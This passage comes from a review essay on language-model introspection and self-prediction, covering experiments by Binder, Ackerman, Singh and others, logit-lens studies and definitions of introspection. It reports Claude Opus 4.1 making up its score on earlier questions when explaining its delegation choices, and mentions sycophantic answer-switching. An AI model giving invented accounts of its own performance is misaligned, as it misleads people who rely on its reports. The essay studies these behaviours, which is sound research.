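- Self-prediction should improve as the answer settles earlier.
- Replacing the early representation of "Fuji" with one of "Everest" should change the prediction from "u" to "v".

### Training models to predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues recorded a model's answers to ordinary prompts, such as continuing a list of animals or choosing between two business decisions. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 questions about its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They used six sets of tasks for training and six others for testing.

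Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

An outside observer trained on the same examples might predict a model as well as the model predicts itself. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two models' predictions.

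| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama each show this advantage over the other, so it can't be because one is a better predictor in general. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But for the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

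The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it could predict only its most likely answer, it would always give "a" as the second letter. If it could predict the whole distribution, it would give "a" a probability of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and "e" a probability of 0.3. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training one model to predict another cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the models must have got the other probabilities elsewhere. Late layers could supply them. If the residual stream contains components for "cat", "bear" and "bat" that are stronger for more likely answers, a fixed mapping from each word to its second letter would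 transfer those strengths to "a" and "e".

The researchers then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own answers and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any self-prediction questions. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If GPT-4o had been relying on memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old answers. The predictions therefore seem to depend, at least partly, on the same weights that produce the answers.

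Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation, in which the network internally computes the answer it would give, then computes the property from that answer. This account fits the models' difficulty in predicting the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Both depend on words that the model would have to write first, and it can't simulate many successive tokens in one forward pass. Training also didn't consistently improve results on tests of self-knowledge further from the training task, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

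But the experiments measured only behaviour, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis. The network could instead compute the answer and the property in parallel from the same features. The features that make a model favour raising prices, for instance, could also make it say it would choose the wealth-seeking option, without any layer representing the choice first. Lindsey attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and doesn't think it shows explicit awareness of its own processing.

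Self-simulation, even if confirmed, would not be a second-order process. Singh and colleagues point out that the model would read the property from the computation that produces the answer, without needing a representation of that computation. Their point is compatible with Ackerman's third claim, which requires only that later layers use what earlier ones computed. But it means a model could predict its answers well and still have no way to judge whether they are right.

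### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

Binder and colleagues' models needed special training to predict their own behavior. Ackerman's Second Chance Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests a related ability without that training. A model gets a question it has answered before, but doesn't see its earlier answer. It also gets instructions to choose a different answer because the first was wrong, which may or may not be true. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said.

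Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. As a control, Ackerman told them that their response had been lost in transmission and that they should choose again. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the control, the normalised lift is

lift = (c − n) / (1 − n)

which is 0 if the feedback makes no difference and 1 if the model always changes its answer. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, for example, its lift is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

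Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman analysed 12 models in more detail. Nine had a significant lift on hard science questions and ten on factual ones. He then tested three other ways in which a model might change its answers more often:

- A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong. Nearly all the models did better.
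- A model that picked implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second the first time. Most models did favour it, but several did not.
- A model that added noise to its choice would spread its probability more evenly over the options. Several models did so.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a lift on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain.

A simple mechanism could explain the preference for the second choice. Suppose the middle layers give options A, B, C and D logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If late layers respond to the feedback by subtracting 2 from the leading option's logit, A falls to 2 and B becomes the top choice. This requires the answer to be settled before the last layers, as Ackerman conjectures, but it doesn't require the model to separately predict its own behaviour.

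A model that simulates its earlier answer should avoid that answer most reliably when it was sure of it. Ackerman found the opposite: models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. He also notes that a model that couldn't tell which of four options it had chosen should still change its answer 75% of the time, and all of the models fell well short of that. But a model that is confident of an answer may also be more likely to reject feedback that it was wrong, especially when the feedback is false. A low lift could partly measure this resistance instead of poor self-prediction.

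The models that did best in this game weren't the ones that did best in Ackerman's Delegate Game, which tests whether models act on their confidence. He concludes that self-prediction is a separate and rarer skill. If one kind of training produced both abilities, as his conjecture suggests, they should appear together more often. Post-training could explain why OpenAI's models did well, but no model played the game both before and after it.

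### Introspect-Bench and attention diffusion

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction in *Me, Myself, and π* with Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that models attempt without special training. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its reply. In another, it predicts the decision it would reach after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. In the third, it works out which prompt led to a text it wrote, and in the fourth, it writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a word.

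Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But scores for predicting a word ranged only from 38% to 60%, and predicting the first word of a reply requires little more than starting to answer the question. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how similar the models are.

The dilemma task goes further because the model must predict the result of reasoning it hasn't done. Let p be the probabilities of actions A and B after the model has reasoned in writing, p′ the model's prediction of those probabilities without reasoning, and p* the probabilities it gives when it answers immediately. Naphade and colleagues compared the three using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In GPT-5.2, the prediction p′ was much closer to p than the immediate answer p* was.

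The divergence can shrink even if the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. Suppose p is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the immediate answer is 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.33. A prediction of 0.7 and 0.3 lowers it to 0.03, but a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 also lowers it, to 0.19, although it contains no information about the decision. If the request for a prediction just makes the model's probabilities more even, they could get closer to p on average without containing any information about its later answer.

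The researchers used the logit lens to study what changes inside Qwen3-32B. In their example, the model's preference for A or B began to differ between the prediction and the immediate answer at layer 60, near the end of the network. At that layer, the last token's attention was spread more widely over the prompt when the model was predicting. They call this attention diffusion and suggest that it lets the model consider the dilemma more broadly. The spread, measured as entropy, was 0.53 higher on average for predictions than for immediate answers. Replacing the attention pattern in the immediate answer with the one from the prediction reproduced 23.9% of the shift between A and B.

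This is causal evidence that the attention pattern matters, but it leaves more than three quarters of the shift unexplained. The instructions for the prediction are also longer, which could raise the entropy by itself. Attention spread evenly over 300 tokens has an entropy 0.41 higher than attention spread evenly over 200. The diffusion result also doesn't show that late layers read an answer already computed in earlier layers, because the last token may only be attending to more of the dilemma's text.

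Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to use random labels as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. When they later asked the model what its first or second word would be, it predicted these labels better than before, even though the training had included no prediction questions. They see this as a sign that ordinary training can produce self-prediction. For the first word, though, a model that simply answered the original question instead of predicting its answer would also give the right label.

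### When a model has no advantage over others

Without special training, models have done worse on other tests. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. For two sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ in one grammatical feature, a model's own preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability it assigns to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model can report its own preferences, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of another model.

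A model is most similar to itself, so it is expected to have some advantage in reporting its own probabilities even without introspection. Song and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage beyond what similarity predicts, and found none in grammar or word prediction. On grammar, a model's replies matched the probabilities of near-copies, trained from a different random starting point, about as well as its own. They also matched the probabilities of the model's base or instruction-tuned counterpart about as well, so post-training had not given models any visible advantage in reporting their own probabilities.

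They make a similar criticism of *Looking Inward*. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because the two models differ in many ways, and a near-copy of Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself. If so, the case for privileged access would be weaker. Ackerman's third claim would be less affected, since a near-copy could predict Llama by simulating its own answer, which would usually match Llama's.

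Late layers also have less information to use in the grammar task. A layer could represent "Fuji", a single answer, before the model writes anything. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which the network computes at different tokens. To use those numbers to report which sentence it prefers, the model would have to combine them for each sentence and compare the results. Failing to do this doesn't show that a model can't predict a property of one short answer.

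Predicting how often a model will behave in a certain way is even further from self-simulation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. To estimate such a rate by simulation, a model would have to simulate many whole conversations, so this result doesn't rule out simulation of a single word. But it does show that success on short answers shouldn't be taken as general self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on its own record could teach it narrow predictions, but these didn't transfer broadly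 and the training changed the behaviour itself.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models mostly fail to predict what they would have decided in a counterfactual case. Its solution is to let the model call its own API with the altered question and see the actual answer, so it doesn't have to simulate that answer internally.

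### Does post-training settle the answer earlier?

Studies of when an answer appears mostly use the logit lens, which has known weaknesses. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as the top-ranked token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens favours some words over others until the very end of the network, and introduced a related method, the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer.

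The most direct comparison of base and post-trained models goes against the conjecture. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) applied both lenses to six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with up to about 16 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. It measured the KL divergence between each layer's next-token distribution and the model's final one. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned model approached its final prediction later in the network than the base model did. Among predictions of similar final confidence, the instruction-tuned models' divergence in late layers was higher by 0.43 with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens.

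Zhou then swapped MLPs between the base and tuned models. Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model increased the late divergence by 0.34, and putting the base model's late MLPs into the tuned model reduced it by 0.51. Swapping early or middle MLPs had much less effect. Post-training therefore seems to give late layers more influence over the next token, whereas Ackerman's conjecture suggests that they should play a smaller part in choosing the response.

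However, the next token isn't always the answer. Suppose "Fuji" is the top prediction in both versions by layer 25, but the tuned model's last layers then rank "The" above it to begin a full sentence. The tuned model's prediction would settle later than the base model's, even though it reached the answer no later. One of Zhou's tests is consistent with this possibility. When he gave a tuned Gemma model the base version's late MLPs, judges preferred the unaltered model's assistant-like style in 95% of comparisons. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. Post-training's changes to the late MLPs apparently affected style more than the answer.

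Multiple-choice questions separate the answer from its wording better. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to find the layer at which the option a model will eventually choose rises most sharply in the ranking. In Qwen3 4B, accuracy on common-sense questions was 26% before that layer, which is close to chance, and 87% from that layer on. The usual layer differed between models:

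| Model | Number of layers | Layer where the answer emerges | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | 32 | 8 |

In these models, the answer already emerges early enough to leave layers for a second step. The answer may also be represented earlier, in a form other than the option's letter. Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on thousands of similar questions generally raised accuracy, but in seven of eight cases it didn't change the layer where the answer emerges. All of these models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training had moved that layer. But its results suggest that self-prediction training might work without changing where the answer emerges, by training the layers after that point to carry out the second step.

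*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers limited support for the idea that instruction tuning makes a model's answer readable at earlier layers. It compares the attention heads behind sycophantic answers in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the important heads were the same in both, but the ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning, while the late heads' effect barely changed. Stronger early heads could help a model settle its answer sooner, but the comparison measures the heads' influence on the output, not the layer at which the answer becomes readable.

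The layer at which an answer settles could also say something about confidence. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to settle later than right ones. The correlation was positive in 97% of its comparisons, but below 0.3 in 80% of them, so the timing would be a weak signal for deciding when to abstain.

No published study appears to have tested the proposed link directly, by measuring when answers settle and how well models predict them in the same models before and after post-training. Nor does anyone seem to have replaced an early answer to see whether the self-prediction changes. Llama 3.1 70B would suit both tests, because its weights are public and it learned to predict its own behavior in Binder and colleagues' experiments. If replacing "Fuji" with "Everest" in its middle layers changed its reply from "u" to "v", its late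 layers would be computing the letter from the answer. If the reply stayed "u", the model would probably be computing the letter some other way.

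## Could the results arise without access to internal states?

A model may decline the question about the Rosenblatt Award because it learned in training to decline questions about minor awards, whether or not it could retrieve the name. There are at least four alternatives of this kind to Ackerman's explanation, and each needs a different control to test it.

| Explanation | What the model would be doing | Control |
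|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | Responding to length, numbers or technical terms | A classifier that sees only the question and learns from the model's past results |
| The topic is one it often misses | Declining anything about minor awards | Comparing questions within a topic, and testing on topics that training didn't cover |
| It has learned facts about models like itself | Applying general knowledge of what language models get wrong | A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes |
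| It infers confidence from its own text | Lowering its rating because its reasoning contains "maybe" | A second model that reads the same text, or a decision made before any text exists |

If a rival explanation does well in one of these controls, the evidence for internal access is weaker, but the model may still have used an internal state. For example, if a classifier can predict a model's refusals from the wording alone, those refusals no longer show that it did. Changing the state while keeping the text the same, as in the newline swap, is more decisive and addresses all four explanations at once, but it requires access to the activations. Outside researchers don't have that access for the largest commercial models, so for those they have to rely on behaviour.

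### The Delegate Game

The Delegate Game, from Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, is a behavioural test of this kind. Each model first took a baseline test of 447 hard science questions and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each set. It then played the game with a teammate. The prompt began with 50 other questions and showed the model's earlier answers, without marking them right or wrong, and whether the teammate had got each question right. For every new question, the model could answer or delegate to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's score.

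A model that can predict which questions it will miss can score much higher in this game. Suppose the model and its teammate are each right half of the time, but the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. It scores 50% on average whether it answers every question or delegates them all, but 70% if it answers the easier half and delegates the rest.

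Ackerman wanted to know whether models answered the questions they had got right in the baseline test, beyond what the look of the question would explain. He used partial correlation, which for a single control variable is

r = (r_dc − r_dx · r_cx) / √((1 − r_dx²)(1 − r_cx²))

where d is the decision to answer, c is whether the baseline answer was right, and x is how easy the question looks. If d and c have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with x, the partial correlation is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. Half of the apparent link disappears.

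He controlled for the field and human-rated difficulty of the science questions, and for the topic and answer type of the factual questions. He also controlled for question length and the share of characters that weren't letters. When a model returned token probabilities, he added a control for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

Ackerman tested 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all released between early 2024 and August 2025. Many had a significant positive partial correlation, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation left after the controls. Few models had a significant result on all four sets.

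Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline probabilities,

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the answer options. With four options, H is 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. Most of the models that return probabilities delegated more when their baseline entropy had been high. The partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This is Ackerman's main reason for suspecting that an internal signal related to the output probabilities guides the decision.

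### Why the effect is small

Part of the problem was that some models rarely delegated, even when the teammate had got all 50 questions right. OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. This bias limits how strongly answering in the game can correlate with being right at baseline. Suppose a model got 30% of the baseline questions right and answers 80% of the questions in the game. Even if it answers every question it got right, the plain correlation can't exceed 0.33. A low score may therefore reflect a badly placed threshold for answering rather than a weak confidence signal.

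When the models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence may also have changed between the two tests.

Ackerman found that surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more on questions with numerical answers, though they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

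When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it sometimes made up its score on the first 50 questions. In one reply it claimed 22% and delegated, and in another it claimed 64% and answered. Ackerman takes this to suggest that no real internal signal was guiding the model's choices.

Models do seem to rely on internal signals more in the game than in simpler tests. Their delegation decisions generally depended less on surface cues and more on baseline entropy than their stated confidence did. In a version without a teammate, where the model could answer or pass, its decisions depended more on the model's estimate of how hard the question would be for people.

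A model could also succeed without any part of it reading its confidence. In the multiple-choice game, the four answer tokens and the delegation token compete to be the next token. If the delegation token always has a logit of 3, the model will answer when its best answer has a logit of 5 and delegate when its best answer has a logit of 2. To test this explanation, Ackerman had selected models output only the decision, then showed them the question again if they chose to answer. They generally still succeeded, but the effect was smaller, so competition between tokens may have contributed to the original result.

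The controls are also fairly limited. They use a handful of descriptors, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text-only classifier used a summary of the whole question. He acknowledges that some models may have learned which kinds of question they are bad at. A stronger text-only control could lower his correlations further, but correcting for the bias towards answering could raise them.

### Knowledge that models share

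Ackerman's controls mostly concern the question, but a model could also rely on information about what language models in general get wrong. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge beyond that. They asked 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. They then compared pairs of models on the problems where one answered yes and the other no. If each model had information about its own abilities, the one that answered yes should have done better.

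Moran and Whiting found only a small advantage, which vanished once they allowed for one model being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. Maths looked like an exception because the reasoning models were trying to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

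This counts against the idea that models' reports contain information specific to each model, but not against an internal signal. Two people who went to the same school may be unsure of the same facts, yet each still relies on their own memory. Models trained on similar text could also have similar familiarity signals. A yes-or-no answer also hides degrees of confidence, and stated confidence often omits information that probes can find. After training models to predict P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues did find that a small part of it was specific to each model.

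Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained the outside observer as well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each model would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Given only the question, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. Given the response too, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

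The question-only result is weaker than it looks because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either trained model. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect an advantage here, and AUROC would be more informative.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence that an observer can predict whether a model's answers are right. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together. It predicted whether the much larger Gemma 3 27B's responses were right with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 when it was trained on Gemma's record alone. It also beat Llama 3 70B's own confidence by 0.265, although Qwen had been trained for this task and Llama had not. Much of what a model needs to judge its answers can therefore come from general patterns in what models get wrong.

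### Reports on activations that the input can predict

In some experiments, researchers ask models to report directly on their activations, which might seem to rule out explanations that don't involve access to internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues re-examined three of these experiments, including Lindsey's concept injection.

Ji-An and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2025. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as someone telling their baby that they loved her or hated her. They trained a probe on the model's activations to tell ethical from unethical actions, and split the probe's scores into two groups. The model saw examples labelled by group and had to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, and they concluded that the model could monitor its own activations.

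But the groups closely followed the ethics of each action, which any reader can judge from the text. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's direction still described the activations but no longer matched anything in the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the more common group.

One objection is that an arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would be hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even with full access to the activations. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, so that they could include enough examples, and got a similar result.

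Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Some of these directions have no obvious meaning. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels from token vectors that no layer of the network had yet processed. The classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions.

In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims, for example that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations, sorted the values into three classes, and had the model predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the bottom-layer vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

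| Model and answer measured | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, answer in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answer in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier learned from about 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt, so the comparison isn't fair. It still shows that the input contains enough information to explain the model's success. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifier may pick up how common each name is.

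Concept injection is different because it leaves the text unchanged, so a model that detects an injection must be using its activations. Singh and colleagues' obsession prompts cast doubt only on what the model detects. When given two choices, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 11% of trials with a real injection but on 49% of trials with an obsession prompt.

One of their less prominent results is more favourable to Lindsey. With a different wording and all three options available, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection on 40% of injection trials, 17% of obsession trials and 12% of normal ones. The model often confused the two manipulations, but it didn't treat them alike. This is only weak evidence, because the rates varied widely between concepts and the researchers had picked the best injection settings from a larger set.

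Singh and colleagues regard another 2025 study, by Plunkett and colleagues, as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as two flats, according to randomly chosen weights for five attributes, without ever showing it the weights. The weights it later reported correlated with those behind its choices at 0.54, while the guesses of a model without this training showed almost no correlation. The reports therefore came from something the model had learned about its own choices. But the model could have learned this as a fact about itself during training, then recalled it without observing any decision.

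Singh and colleagues thank Lindsey, Steinmetz Yalon and her co-author Mor Geva for their feedback, but don't say whether any of them accepts the criticism. They grant that the researchers they criticise define introspection by function and don't claim the stronger kind discussed in the paper. Their controls don't undermine the newline swap result, since the rating changed there while the question and answer stayed the same.

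### Confidence inferred from written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can also base its stated confidence on what it has written. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered and then chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, where the reasoning models were hardly more accurate, one based on Qwen2.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for its non-reasoning counterpart.

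Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, so comparing its two modes would best isolate the effect of reasoning. But the paper reports identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and for another model, QwQ, on every measure in its main tables. One set is probably a copying error, so the comparison is unreliable.

The other experiments are more informative. Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at ten points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. In the reasoning models, confidence became more informative as the text went on, while accuracy changed little. The non-reasoning models showed no such trend. They then had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of the Qwen2.5-based model and asked for the rating again.

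| Reasoning the model could read | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, second question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The text clearly affects the rating. Removing the alternatives makes the model more overconfident, as a person might become after reading only one side of an argument. Removing the hedging words also makes it overconfident, but its confidence then ranks answers better than before, so it isn't just counting those words. Even with no reasoning, the AUROC is well above 0.5, so some of the information was available before the model wrote anything.

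Three examples of this kind of reasoning gave GLM-4, a non-reasoning model, much of the benefit without any change to its weights. Its AUROC on trivia rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.03. Making the reasoning longer didn't reliably help alone.

If a model's confidence comes from the text, another reader of that text should be able to judge it equally well. Yoon and colleagues' main experiments don't test this, but other work suggests an outside reader can often do so. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of what models wrote while deciding whether they could solve a problem. It did better than the typical model's own judgment on three of the six benchmarks. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate classifier that read the solutions did nearly as well as the trained model's stated confidence on familiar questions, though it did worse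 on new ones.

If a second model can detect a model's doubt from its text, that doesn't mean the first model lacked an internal signal. Suppose the first model retrieves a name only weakly, and this makes it write "or was it someone else?" The second model can detect the doubt from those words, but the doubt began as an internal state of the first. Writing the doubt down could also carry it from the first model's late layers back to its early ones.

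Text can also mislead the model that wrote it. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models reasoned and answered repeatedly with their earlier attempts still in view. After one round, they were almost certain of their answers but no more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the prompt attributed them to the user and as high as 60% when it attributed them to the model. The attribution can explain that difference, since the wording of the answers was the same.

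*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a weak correlation between models' confidence ratings and their prior knowledge that the fame of the subject doesn't explain. Models read a document that contradicted a fact, decided which to believe and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their written arguments were nearly the same whichever way they decided. For obscure facts, fame didn't predict the decision, but the ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with whether the model had known the fact, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

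### Is a causal link enough?

Whether these results count as introspection depends partly on the definition. Comsa and Shanahan's is the most permissive in the debate. According to *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, they call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Gemma's confidence ratings would qualify where they are accurate, because they depend on a state stored at the newline.

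The best argument for a permissive definition is that people might fail a stricter one. Psychologists have found that people judge how well they will remember something partly by shallow cues such as familiarity. Singh and colleagues also mention philosophers who think that we infer our own mental states much as we infer other people's, or that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. If a feeling of familiarity can give a person self-knowledge, it is hard to see why a familiarity signal that leads a model to say "I don't know" couldn't do the same for the model. Someone who needs a model to decline questions it would get wrong also needs only a reliable causal link.

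Sceptics reply that causal links are too easy to find to show that a model examines its internal states. The *Skepticism* essay compares some experiments to asking people whether they feel pain, pinching them, and taking "ouch" for a yes. The cry is accurate and the pain caused it, but the person hasn't examined anything. This is another form of the worry about causal bypassing.

A model that merely recognises hard topics fails Song and colleagues' test of privileged access, because an outsider could recognise them too. But whether a model passes also depends on the outsider. If someone trained a better classifier, a report that now counts as introspective would no longer count, even though the model had not changed.

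Privileged access may also be too weak to show that a model represents its own states. The *Skepticism* essay gives the example of asking a model whether it would say that Lincoln was the 14th president. To answer, the model only has to consider whether Lincoln was the 14th president. It might therefore predict its own reply better than any outsider could without representing anything about itself.

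Singh and colleagues therefore add a condition, that some state in the network must represent another state as the network's own. In their programming analogy, every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, calling a metal strip that bends with the temperature a representation of temperature explains nothing more unless some system uses it as one. They would accept a signal as evidence for the stronger kind of introspection if it generalises across different problems in the model's processing, later layers use it to hedge or recalibrate, and researchers can separate it from the cue that triggers it.

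The definitions give different verdicts on the ways in which a model might come to decline a question:

| Why the model declines | Causal link | Privileged access | Representation of its own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording suggests a hard topic | No | No | No |
| Its best answer is too weak to beat "I don't know" | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Later layers read a separate evaluation of the answer | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
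| It has written "maybe" several times | Only through the text | Not if the outsider can read the text | Possibly |

First-order confidence, in the second row, is the hardest case. A sceptic can say that nothing in such a network is about the network itself. On this view, one option was weak and the network selected a stronger one, much as a balance tips towards the heavier side. If this counted as introspection, every close decision would be introspective.

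A defender can reply that "I don't know" is a different kind of response from naming a person. Choosing it at the right moments requires the network to base its response on the strength of its own evidence, which is much of what we want from self-knowledge. This reply is more convincing if later layers use that strength to produce several kinds of response, such as hedging, looking something up or declining, than if a weak answer is simply outscored by one fixed alternative. The late layers in Ackerman's proposal could work either way, and he doesn't specify which.
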